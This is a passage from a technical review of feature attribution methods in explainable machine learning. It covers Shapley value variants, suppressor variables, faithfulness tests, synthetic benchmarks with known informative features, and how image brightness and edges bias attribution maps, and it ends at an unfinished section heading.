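Marginal expectations, like shuffling, create unrealistic inputs, such as one person's very high body mass index (BMI) combined with another person's very small waist. A linear model treats such a combination like any other, but training data do not constrain what a more flexible model does there. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild models' predictions by adding up their partial dependence curves. With a correlation of 0.85 between simulated features, the curves reproduced 89% and 91% of the variance in the predictions of two models based on decision trees, but only 54% and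 62% for a neural network and a support vector machine with smooth curves. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the smooth models give extreme outputs for combinations that rarely occur, while a tree's outputs stay within the range it learned. They did not test this explanation directly.

Conditional expectations avoid unrealistic inputs but can credit features that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. Two features are always equal, both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns x₁ without looking at x₂. When both are 1, the conditional values are

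v(none) = ½, v(x₁) = 1, v(x₂) = 1, v(x₁, x₂) = 1

so each feature gets a share of ¼. Knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁ for guessing the output, and the method rewards x₂ for that. With marginal expectations, v(x₂) stays at ½, and x₂ gets nothing.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so the SHAP software used marginal expectations as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because marginal expectations are right in principle.

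They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the model. The numbers cause the output, however the true features affect each other in the world. To find the effect of one number, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. In causal inference, this is called an intervention, written do(x₁), as opposed to an observation. Setting a number by hand gives us no information about the others, so they keep their usual joint distribution, and the average output is exactly the marginal expectation. We don't need to know how the features are related in the world to make this argument.

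Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and motion recordings from smartphones. They defined the correct score as a feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, and the marginal values came much closer to this score. However, that formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments show how far the two versions differ but do not provide independent evidence for either.

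The main objection to marginal expectations is that they require running the model on "impossible data points", as Frye and colleagues pointed out in work that Chen and colleagues describe. If such points never occur in use, the model's behaviour on them may seem irrelevant to explaining what it does in practice.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They call the marginal values "true to the model" and the conditional ones "true to the data". To compare the two for explaining a model, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on a large set of loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by either marginal or conditional value, then set up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly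 guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change that results from setting that feature to its average.

To test attribution methods for biological discovery, researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They first fitted Lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, which tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the whole group and identified more of the 40 genes. But marginal values worked about as well with Elastic Net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties and spreads the weights over correlated genes. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

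Credit for an unused feature can also be useful. Chen and colleagues used health survey data from 25,535 people to train a model without BMI to predict death within five years. The conditional values still gave BMI some credit because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features. Conditional values could similarly be used to detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers had removed, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simply looking at correlations could show this too.

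Neither side of this dispute offers a way to give a suppressor no credit. In the Gaussian example, the conditional version halves the credit of x₂ in the case shown but does not eliminate it. "True to the data" therefore doesn't mean that a score reflects a feature's own association with the target. The conditional version gives x₂ no credit when x₂ joins first, because x₂ adds nothing alone. All of x₂'s credit comes from the orders in which x₁, the collider, joins first.

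### Intervening on the other features

Martin and Haufe try to remove exactly this part of the credit with a method they call cc-Shapley, for "causal context". They measure how much a feature Xⱼ reveals about the target Y when someone sets the features in S by hand instead of observing them:

I(Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

They then average this quantity over all sets S with the usual Shapley probabilities. An intervention cuts the arrows that lead into the features in S, so the values of those features no longer depend on their causes and the features can no longer act as colliders.

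The intervention in cc-Shapley changes a feature in the world, so its effect depends on what causes what. Janzing and colleagues instead change the value that the model receives. cc-Shapley also explains the target rather than the output of a particular model.

In the breakfast example, 15% of patients have diabetes. The probability of diabetes is about 7% given only a glucose reading of 125. It rises to 99.8% if the patient also ate nothing, and falls to almost zero if the patient ate 100 units of carbohydrates. Ordinary Shapley values, with v(S) = E[Y | S], therefore give the carbohydrate feature a score of about +0.46 for the patient who ate nothing and −0.04 for the patient who ate 100 units.

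cc-Shapley scores the carbohydrate feature as if a doctor had forced the patient's glucose to 125. The doctor can then learn nothing from the level about why it is high, so knowing about breakfast doesn't help to diagnose diabetes, and the feature gets a score of zero. cc-Shapley scores glucose in the opposite situation, with breakfast set by the doctor and glucose observed. That score includes the gain in diagnostic accuracy from knowing what the patient ate, so the suppressor's usefulness counts toward the feature whose noise it removes.

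Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets no credit if no open path connects it with the target in the causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which. For instance, the collider blocks every path between breakfast and diabetes. If the graph shows every independence in the data, the method has the statistical association property. The method can still credit features that matter only together. In the example where y is 1 when two fair coins land differently, the coins cause y, and each gets a score of ¼ when they differ.

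The correction can also reverse the sign of a misleading attribution. In another simulated diabetes example, a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look like evidence against diabetes, because BMI could also explain high blood sugar. With cc-Shapley, a high BMI counted as evidence for diabetes.

In a larger test, Martin and Haufe used 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each. They compared one feature's regression weight on its own with its weight after they added a second feature. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's weight greatly, but setting it by intervention left the weight unchanged.

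They also analyzed real measurements of eight proteins in cells, predicting the amount of one, PKA, from the others. Ordinary Shapley values were negative for some high levels of the protein P38 and mixed or negative for another protein, PKC. The cc-Shapley values were closer to each protein's own association with PKA, which was slightly positive for PKC. Given the causal graph, collider bias is a plausible reason for the difference, but no correct scores were available for comparison.

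Other causal versions of Shapley values do not solve the breakfast example. One intervenes on the scored feature as well as the others, and gives breakfast and glucose zero credit because neither causes diabetes here. Another applies interventions to the model's output, which again makes breakfast look protective. A third, by Frye and colleagues, adds features only in causal order. Martin and Haufe adapted it so that it gives breakfast no credit and glucose some. But the adapted version gives no credit to a feature that the target influences only through a third variable, although it does credit a feature that influences the target in this way.

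The main limitation of cc-Shapley is that it requires knowing the causal graph and assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others. In the linear test, an algorithm inferred the graph from the data, but it relied on linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise. In most applications, experts would have to supply the graph. A mistake in the graph can restore the original problem. For example, if someone drew arrows from breakfast and glucose to diabetes, Martin and Haufe's theorem implies that the method would return the ordinary Shapley values.

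The method also requires a lot of computation, because it fits two models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. It only works for features with a fixed meaning. This excludes the pixels of ordinary photographs, since the same pixel may show an ear in one picture and grass in the next. The scores do not generally add up to a prediction, because the method treats the scored feature differently from the rest.

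### Why faithfulness tests reward credit for suppressors

Most researchers do not know which features should get credit, so they often judge attribution methods with faithfulness tests, such as the image-patch test on VGG-16. A method passes if removing the features it scores highest makes the predictions much worse. Pixel flipping applies the same test to single pixels.

Wilming and colleagues analyzed a simple version of pixel flipping for the Gaussian example, which removes a feature by setting its weight to zero. With the weight of x₁ scaled to 1, removing x₂ raises the squared error by c²s₁², or 0.512. This is half the increase from shuffling, and it is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a method that gives x₂ a high score will appear faithful. In their view, the tests share a weakness with the attribution methods, which is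 that neither properly accounts for how the features depend on one another.

The example with eleven sensors shows how large the reward can be. The table gives the average squared error after the first removal for the fixed model, which averages ten sensors and subtracts the eleventh, and for the best linear model after retraining.

| First feature removed | Error, fixed model | Error, retrained model |
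|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| A sensor that records the signal | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| The sensor that records only the disturbance | 1.10 | 0.52 |

A method that ranks the eleventh sensor first does far better on this test than one that ranks an informative sensor first. The retrained column corresponds to ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that trains a new model after each removal. Retraining makes the inputs realistic again, but it can't restore the information about the disturbance.

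In the two-feature example, removing x₁ lowers accuracy more than removing x₂, so a test that removes the highest-scored features first doesn't reward a method for ranking x₂ first. But some tests remove the lowest-scored features first, and a method does well if little changes. Suppose we add a third feature that is unrelated noise. If a method gives both uninformative features a score of zero, their order of removal is arbitrary. Accuracy immediately falls to 86.8% if x₂ is removed first. A method that credits x₂ does better because the test removes x₂ later.

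Replacing x₂ with the best guess based on x₁ would avoid unrealistic combinations, but the model's score would then always have the same sign as x₁, so accuracy would again be 86.8%. The noise information in x₂ is useful because x₁ alone does not provide it, so every form of removal loses it.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose a different kind of test, which does not remove features. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, they argue, it should be possible to reproduce the model's predictions from it. They represent the explanation as one curve per feature, cⱼ, and add up the curves:

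g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

Partial dependence plots already provide such curves. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer build them by averaging each feature's scores over cases with similar values of that feature. They then measure the share of variance in the model's outputs that g reproduces on new data. They fit only the constant, so a flexible learner cannot make up for a poor explanation.

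Selbæk and Hammer do not discuss suppressors, but the Gaussian example shows that their test rewards crediting them. The partial dependence curves are x₁ and −1.01x₂. Their sum is the model itself, so g reproduces 100% of the variance. If we replace the curve for x₂ with a flat line, the error variance is 0.512, the same quantity that pixel flipping measures. The variance of the model's output is 1.288, so the result falls to

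1 − 0.512/1.288 = 0.60

Changing the curve for x₁ can make up only part of the loss. The best reconstruction from x₁ alone is the conditional average given x₁, 0.36x₁ + 0.64 tanh(x₁/0.8), which reproduces about 74% of the variance. Any explanation that correctly shows no association between x₂ and the target therefore scores lower than one that credits x₂.

Selbæk and Hammer also apply the test to the real outcome instead of the model's output. The problem remains because x₂ helps predict the outcome. The two partial dependence curves together explain 71% of the variance in y, but only 20% when the curve for x₂ is replaced with a flat line.

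The test is useful for detecting explanations that misdescribe the model. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations for models of 13 real datasets by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, then checked whether six quality measures rated the originals higher. Their own measure did so 96.7% of the time, close to the best result of 98.0%. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on few features usually rated the damaged versions higher. However, this comparison treats the original explanation as correct by definition. If the original credits a suppressor, a measure that rates it lower for doing so scores no better in the comparison.

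## Tests on synthetic data with known informative features

Faithfulness tests rate methods higher for crediting suppressors, so they cannot show when that credit is misleading. A more direct test compares a method's scores with a list of the features that are associated with the target. Nobody has a complete list for real data. Researchers can test each feature for an association, but with limited data they will miss weak associations and find accidental ones.

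*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) argues that expert judgement is not a reliable substitute for known informative features. Medical researchers often use machine learning to look for relationships that experts have missed, so if a method highlights part of a scan that no radiologist marked, the highlight may be an error or a discovery. Experts can also mark the wrong regions, for example because of a chance correlation in a small study, a confounder or a suppressor. A method that correctly ignored such a region would then seem to have missed something.

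Synthetic data avoid this problem. Researchers write down the equation that generates the data, so they decide in advance which features contain signal.

### A linear benchmark

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 × 8 pixels with the equation

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

Here x is the list of 64 pixel values, and y is the class, either +1 or −1. The signal pattern a and the distractor pattern d are the same in all images. The random number ρ sets the strength of the distractor in each image, and η is noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal is in the two left corners and the distractor is in the two upper corners, as in Haufe and colleagues' simulated brain recordings. The correct pixels to credit are those where a is not zero, so any credit in the right half of the image is a false positive.

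Wilming and colleagues scaled the three components to the same overall size and chose λ values that sum to 1, with λ₂ equal to λ₃. They tried five values of λ₁, from 0 to 0.08, and generated 100 datasets for each, with 800 training images and 200 validation images per dataset. At λ₁ = 0.08, the classifiers were almost always right. At λ₁ = 0, where the images contain no signal, accuracy was 50% on the validation images but 60% on the training images, a sign of slight overfitting.

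The best possible classifier for these images is linear. Wilming and colleagues trained logistic regression both with standard statistical software and as a single-layer neural network, because some attribution methods work only on neural networks. The two sets of weights were highly correlated but not identical.

They used two main measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so guessing gives 0.5. PREC90 is based only on the highest scores. It is the share of informative pixels among those scoring above a threshold that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below. PREC90 does not penalize a method much for leaving out informative pixels, since a model may not use all of them. Both measures ignore the sign of a score.

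The table summarizes the results for maps of the whole model when the signal was strong. For methods that explain one image at a time, Wilming and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over all validation images.

| Method | Separation of informative pixels from the rest |
|---|---|
| Linear pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Close to perfect |
| Correlation | Nearly as good, but more variable |
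| SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME, two versions of permutation importance | Poor, with an AUROC of about 0.6 |
| Anchors | Poor |

FIRM measures how much the conditional average of the output varies with a feature, and Anchors searches for a small set of features that keeps the prediction stable. The four most successful methods all depend on how each pixel covaries with the model's output. This version of SHAP accounts for correlations between features. Its moderate result is consistent with the Gaussian example, where accounting for those correlations reduced the suppressor's credit without removing it.

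Permutation importance and LRP gave much more credit to the upper right corner, which contains distractor but no signal, than to the lower left corner, which contains signal but no distractor. The same reversal occurs in the example with eleven sensors.

In a harder version, Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left corner. That left only 8 of the 64 pixels with signal, and the distractor covered all 8, so the classifiers had to rely more on the upper right corner. PREC90 fell considerably for the methods that credit suppressors, and the same four methods remained the best.

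The correct pixels in this benchmark are the same in every image, so a method can do well even if its maps depend little on the image they are supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues noticed that the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image closely matched each method's average map and barely resembled the image itself.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to non-linear problems. They generated datasets of 40,000 images, each 64 × 64 pixels, with T and L shapes made of four square blocks. A classifier has to solve one of four tasks.

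| Task | What distinguishes the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background |
| Rigid | A T or an L anywhere in the image, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, each added or subtracted; the class depends on whether the two signs match |

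The background is independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, or a grey-scale photograph. Smoothing makes nearby pixels similar, so a model can use pixels outside a shape to estimate the background underneath it, which makes those pixels suppressors.

These suppressors can be very strong. Clark and colleagues smoothed the noise with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels, so two background pixels r pixels apart have a correlation c of about exp(−r²/400). The correlation is 0.998 for adjacent pixels and still 0.85 for pixels 8 apart, the width of one block. As in the two-feature Gaussian example, subtracting the best estimate of the noise removes a share c² of its variance, which is 73% at 8 pixels.

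The researchers trained three kinds of model: logistic regression, a network with four fully connected layers, and a small convolutional network. They used only models that reached about 80% accuracy or more, which limited logistic regression to the linear task. They then compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that use no information about the model: the outputs of two edge-detection filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers, and the image itself.

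One measure, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total absolute score that falls on the correct pixels. Another uses the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much of the score would have to move, and how far, to match the correct map.

Clark and colleagues found that attribution maps were usually worse with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise. The difference was clearest for mass accuracy in the rigid task. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter did better than nearly all the attribution methods in the rigid and XOR tasks, probably because a smooth background contains few sharp changes, so an edge filter responds mostly to the outline of the shape. A method can therefore score well on these images by finding what stands out, even if it reveals nothing about the model.

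No attribution method was best in every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in two tasks where the shapes stay in fixed positions, the linear task and, with the fully connected network, the XOR task. They did worse in the rigid task, where the shapes move. Two networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different maps. Maps for the convolutional network were better in the rigid task, while those for the fully connected network were better in the multiplicative and XOR tasks.

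### The correct answer when pixels are informative only together

In the XOR task, no single pixel is associated with the class. Each pixel of the T is brighter than the background in half the images of each class and darker in the other half. We can determine the class only by comparing the T with the L, as in the example where two fair coins together determine y. If we applied the statistical association property to each pixel separately, every pixel should get a score of zero.

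Clark and colleagues avoid this result by also accepting features that are related to the target "by construction". In the XOR task, they count a pixel as correct if one of the shapes covers it. They write that this definition is equivalent to the earlier one, which requires a feature to depend statistically on the target. The two are not equivalent for the XOR task, because the earlier definition judges each pixel individually.

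In the rigid task, a single pixel away from the image's borders also contains no information about the class, because a T and an L are equally likely to cover it. The correct pixels in this task are those that the shape covers in the particular image. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the correct set always includes the positions of both shapes, because the absence of an L is as informative as the presence of a T.

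In the multiplicative task with a noise background, multiplying by a shape changes how much a pixel varies but not its average. The pixel is therefore associated with the class but has zero covariance with it, so a covariance map would not highlight it.

Defining important features by how the data were generated can separate shape pixels from suppressors, even though both are independent of the class on their own and useful in combination, because the class determines the shape but does not influence the surrounding background. Wilming and colleagues had already described such structural relationships as a more fundamental basis for importance than statistical association. They preferred association because researchers can test it in real data. They expected the two definitions to agree in most cases, but the definitions disagree in the XOR task.

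### Brain scans and sentences

Two later benchmarks use more realistic data. Oliveira and colleagues took real brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each image. The lesions in an image were either all round or all irregular, and a classifier had to tell which. The correct pixels to credit are those inside the lesions. Brain tissue outside them could act as a suppressor, because it can help a model estimate the tissue that a lesion covers.

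The researchers used VGG-16, the image classifier from the earlier tests of PatternAttribution. They pretrained some copies to classify everyday photographs and others to tell men's brain scans from women's, then trained the copies on the lesions to varying degrees. Among models of similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain scans gave better maps with every attribution method.

For text, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) created *GECOBench* from 1,610 sentences about the plots of well-known books. They wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each sentence, and a model had to identify the version. In one dataset they changed all gendered words, and in the other only those that refer to the subject. An attribution method should credit only the changed words, because all other words are identical across the three versions and therefore independent of the label.

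Eight attribution methods were tested on BERT, a language model trained on a large collection of text and then adapted to the task in several ways. None concentrated as much of its score on the correct words as a simple baseline that scored each word by its covariance with the label.

### Suppressors, training and scoring rules

A method can score low on one of these benchmarks without crediting suppressors. The model may have learned something unintended, or the scoring rule may penalize the method for measuring something else.

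The linear benchmark provides the clearest evidence for suppressors. The raw weights and the linear pattern come from the same trained model, but only the pattern reliably separated signal from distractor, so the model had learned enough for a correct map. Estimation error probably also contributed to the difference, since 800 images are not enough to determine 64 weights exactly, and multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix can reduce the effect of such errors.

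In *XAI-TRIS*, the comparison between backgrounds is harder to interpret because the signal strength also changed. Clark and colleagues adjusted the signal's share, α, for each task and background until the models were accurate enough. The table gives α and the accuracy of the fully connected network.

| Task | Independent noise | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | α = 0.03, 87.9% | α = 0.02, 100.0% |
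| Multiplicative | α = 0.64, 85.8% | α = 0.04, 89.2% |
| Rigid | α = 0.575, 88.9% | α = 0.375, 99.5% |
| XOR | α = 0.1, 99.9% | α = 0.1, 100.0% |

Mass accuracy fell most clearly in the rigid task, but the shapes in that task were also fainter on the smoothed backgrounds, so some of the fall may come from the weaker signal. The XOR task is the fairest comparison because α was the same for both backgrounds. Clark and colleagues mention that they could instead have fixed the signal strength for all tasks and backgrounds.

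The accuracies nevertheless support part of their explanation. In the linear task, the network did better on smoothed backgrounds even though the signal was weaker and the noise had the same overall size, so it must have used the correlation between pixels to cancel noise. Poor accuracy is also unlikely to explain the worse maps, because this network was more accurate with smoothed noise in every task. When Clark and colleagues later used whitening to remove the correlations from smoothed 8 × 8 images, average scores nearly returned to the level for independent noise, which is further evidence for the explanation.

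The maps were imperfect even with independent noise, which contains no suppressors. Small errors in many pixels can lower mass accuracy. In the linear task, the two shapes cover about 512 of the 4,096 pixels. A map that gives each of these a score of 1 and every other pixel a score of 0.1 ranks the pixels perfectly, but its mass accuracy is only 512 / (512 + 358), or 59%. Its precision, calculated on the 512 highest-scoring pixels, would be 100%.

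A model's earlier training can affect attribution scores on the more realistic benchmarks. Wilming and colleagues give two possible reasons for the low scores on BERT: suppressors and gender bias from its original training text. For example, BERT may have learned to associate "kitchen" with women. If it still relies on that association, an attribution method that highlights "kitchen" has found a real flaw in the model, but the benchmark counts the highlight as an error. To test the role of earlier training, Wilming and colleagues trained a small attention model only on their balanced sentences. Most methods did much better on it, and gradient times input came close to the covariance baseline. This suggests that BERT's earlier training explains part of the shortfall, although the small model also differs from BERT in size and structure.

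In the dataset with changes only to the subject, a model also has to work out which gendered word refers to the subject, for example in a sentence about a man and his aunt. The surrounding words help it do this even though they are independent of the label, so credit for them could reflect how the model correctly identifies the subject.

Other researchers use scoring rules that count crediting a suppressor as correct. According to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), the OpenXAI benchmark treats logistic regression coefficients as the correct explanation for every input. In the Gaussian example, that rule would require a weight of −1.01 for x₂, whereas Wilming and colleagues require zero. *Rule of Thumb* objects that such a rule favours methods that return the same explanation for every input. The linear benchmark of Wilming and colleagues has the same weakness, but the rigid task and the lesion data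 do not, because their correct pixels vary between images.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) uses data with a known distribution to calculate exact Shapley values based on conditional expectations, and measures how far each method's scores are from them. The correct score of x₂ in the Gaussian case with x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1 would then be 0.52. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) takes a third approach, generating the target from the features with a known function and deriving each feature's true contribution from that function. If the function is x₁ − x₂, then x₂ contributes to the target by definition.

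These rules measure agreement with a model or a function, whereas Wilming and colleagues measure agreement with associations in the data. A method can do well by one rule and fail by another even if it contains no mistake. The linear benchmark shows that people who use LIME or permutation importance to find features associated with the target will often be misled when noise is correlated, but it can't show that either method describes a model badly.

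### Larger models and independent evidence

Most of the networks in these tests are tiny by current standards, and the largest, VGG-16 and BERT, date from the 2010s. The reason for crediting suppressors does not depend on size, since a more capable model should be at least as able to use an uninformative feature to cancel noise. But we can't infer from the benchmarks how often this happens in large models, which depends on how strongly noise is correlated in their data and how much accuracy they gain by cancelling it. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply elsewhere, and recommend running simulations with realistic data for each field.

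The linear benchmark, *XAI-TRIS*, the lesion images and the gender-balanced sentences all come from Stefan Haufe's research group in Berlin and its collaborators. The same group built *EXACT* (2024), a platform that combines several existing datasets so that others can test new methods. The shared origin matters less for the linear results, since anyone can check the underlying formulas, than for the non-linear tasks, where the conclusions depend on choices such as the signal strength, the network and the measure of success.

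Independent replication is limited. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reuses *XAI-TRIS* and the lesion images to test a new method. Two of its three authors work at the Technical University of Denmark, but the third, Haufe, also co-wrote *XAI-TRIS*.

Other groups have found related problems without repeating these experiments. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, tested twelve methods on simulated brain recordings with known informative features. Several methods, including the widely used saliency map, proved unreliable when the researchers randomized the model's weights or the labels. This is evidence of a different fault than crediting suppressors. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) is more relevant to correlated noise. It lists correlated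 predictors as a recurring limitation of attribution in the earth sciences, and warns that a model can keep its accuracy after researchers select features by attribution score, even if those features do not reflect the right physical mechanism.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda ran what is still the main independent test of suppression itself. They found false positives mostly when the signal was weak.

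## Brightness and edges in image attributions

The suppressors in the earlier examples got credit because using them helped the model predict accurately. In image models, credit can also be misplaced for a reason that depends more on the image than on the model. Scores tend to be larger where a test image is bright or has sharp edges, whether or not those pixels carry information about the target. *XAI-TRIS* hinted at this, since an edge filter that used no information about the model beat nearly all the attribution methods in two tasks.

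### How a picture's appearance enters the scores

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so the size of a score is roughly proportional to brightness wherever the gradients are about equally large. A pixel with a value of 0.8 then scores about twice as high as one with a value of 0.4. A black pixel has a value of 0, so it scores zero even if the model's decision depends on it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline and the basic LRP rule also include the pixel's value as a factor.

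The argument for multiplying the gradient by the pixel values is that the product represents each pixel's contribution to the output. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the averaging method of that name, points out that the resulting map can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black is encoded as zero. An edge in the image can also produce an edge in the map when the gradient has none.

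In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) demonstrated the problem by pasting a black square onto a random half of 4,000 photographs and training a network to detect it. The network was 99.8% accurate. Although the square was the only informative part of a picture, Rectified Gradients gave every pixel in the square a score of zero, because the method ends by multiplying by the input, which is zero for black pixels. Many programs shift pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5, so mid-grey pixels score zero instead. With that shift, the method worked poorly on photographs of great grey owls. Leaving out the multiplication removed the bias.

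Edges can appear in a map even without the multiplication, because a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) analyzes a network with a single filter, followed by ReLUs whose outputs are summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. Every pixel in a uniform area has the same combination of active ReLUs and therefore the same gradient, but the combination changes at an edge, so the gradient can change there too.

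For example, suppose the filter subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right, and a row of pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. Only the difference across the edge is positive, so only one ReLU is active. The gradient is −1 at the last dark pixel, +1 at the first bright pixel and zero elsewhere. The map shows the edge even though the filter is untrained.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

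In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues compared how a picture's appearance and what a network had learned influenced attributions. They trained small convolutional networks on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the balanced setting, 50% of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. In the third setting, no picture had it. They trained 25 networks in each setting, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

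The table gives the average AUROC, which here is the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Training setting | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No watermarks in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the confounded networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, so these networks had used the watermark as a shortcut. An attribution method that reveals what a network has learned should therefore distinguish the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

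Clark and colleagues applied five methods to every test picture, with and without the watermark. The methods were DeConvNet, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, and two variants of LRP. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the basic rule to stabilize the division, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. For each map, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's pixels got no extra credit.

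The next table shows the ratios for watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two rows use no network, so they are the same in every setting.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
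| Laplace edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pixel values of the picture | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the same pictures without the watermark, the five methods had ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. The watermarked area therefore got roughly twice the average importance in all three settings. The highest ratios came from networks trained without the watermark. If the scores mainly reflected information about the class, the confounded networks should have had clearly the highest ratios. Moving the watermark to a random place in each picture gave similar results.

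The presence of the watermark explained between 45% (DeConvNet) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in the ratio across all three settings. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. These figures somewhat understate the effect of training, because half of the pictures behind them have no watermark and a ratio near 1 in both settings. The increase in the ratio from the unmarked to the watermarked version of a picture gives a more direct comparison. With LRP-αβ, the ratio rose by 1.02 for the confounded networks and 0.72 for the balanced ones, or 41% more for the confounded networks. With integrated gradients, it rose by 0.74 and 0.65, or 14% more. Even so, someone who sees a bright watermark in a single map can't tell which kind of network produced it.

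Some of the credit that the watermark received in networks trained without it may be correct, even though they could not have learned any link between the watermark and the class, because a network can respond to something new. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test data, so the watermark did change their outputs. However, the size of the credit does not match the size of the disturbance. From unmarked to balanced test data, AUROC fell by 0.07 for the confounded networks and by only 0.03 for the watermark-free networks, yet the watermark-free networks had higher ratios. AUROC measures changes in the outputs only indirectly. A better test would compare the watermark's total score with the change in each output when the watermark is removed.

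### The same pictures with inverted colour values

The watermark made pictures brighter and added sharp edges. To find out which mattered more, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted values, so that 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information as before, and new networks classified them about equally well. The edge filter's absolute output did not change, but the pale watermark now had low pixel values instead of high ones.

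| Method | Effect of the watermark on the ratio, inverted values |
|---|---|
| DeConvNet | Rises in all settings |
| LRP-αβ | Rises in all settings |
| Integrated gradients | Falls in the confounded and balanced settings, no visible change in the third |
| Gradient SHAP | Falls in all settings |
| LRP-ε | Falls in all settings |
| Laplace edge filter | Rises |
| Pixel values of the picture | Falls |

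The three methods whose results changed direction all multiply by the pixel's value or by its difference from a baseline of zero. To see how this can change the results, suppose a network's output rises by 2 for each unit of brightness at either of two pixels, one in the watermark with a brightness of 0.9 and one in the background with a brightness of 0.3. Gradient times input gives them scores of 1.8 and 0.6. Inverting the values changes them to 0.1 and 0.7, and a network that gives the same output for the inverted image has a gradient of −2 at both pixels. The scores are now −0.2 and −1.4, so the background pixel appears more important, although only the encoding of the picture has changed and the decision is the same.

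For integrated gradients, inverting the pixel values amounts to replacing a black baseline with a white one. Clark and colleagues conclude that LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP depend strongly on raw pixel values, while DeConvNet and LRP-αβ respond more to edges and other visible structure.

### Animals, vehicles and lightness

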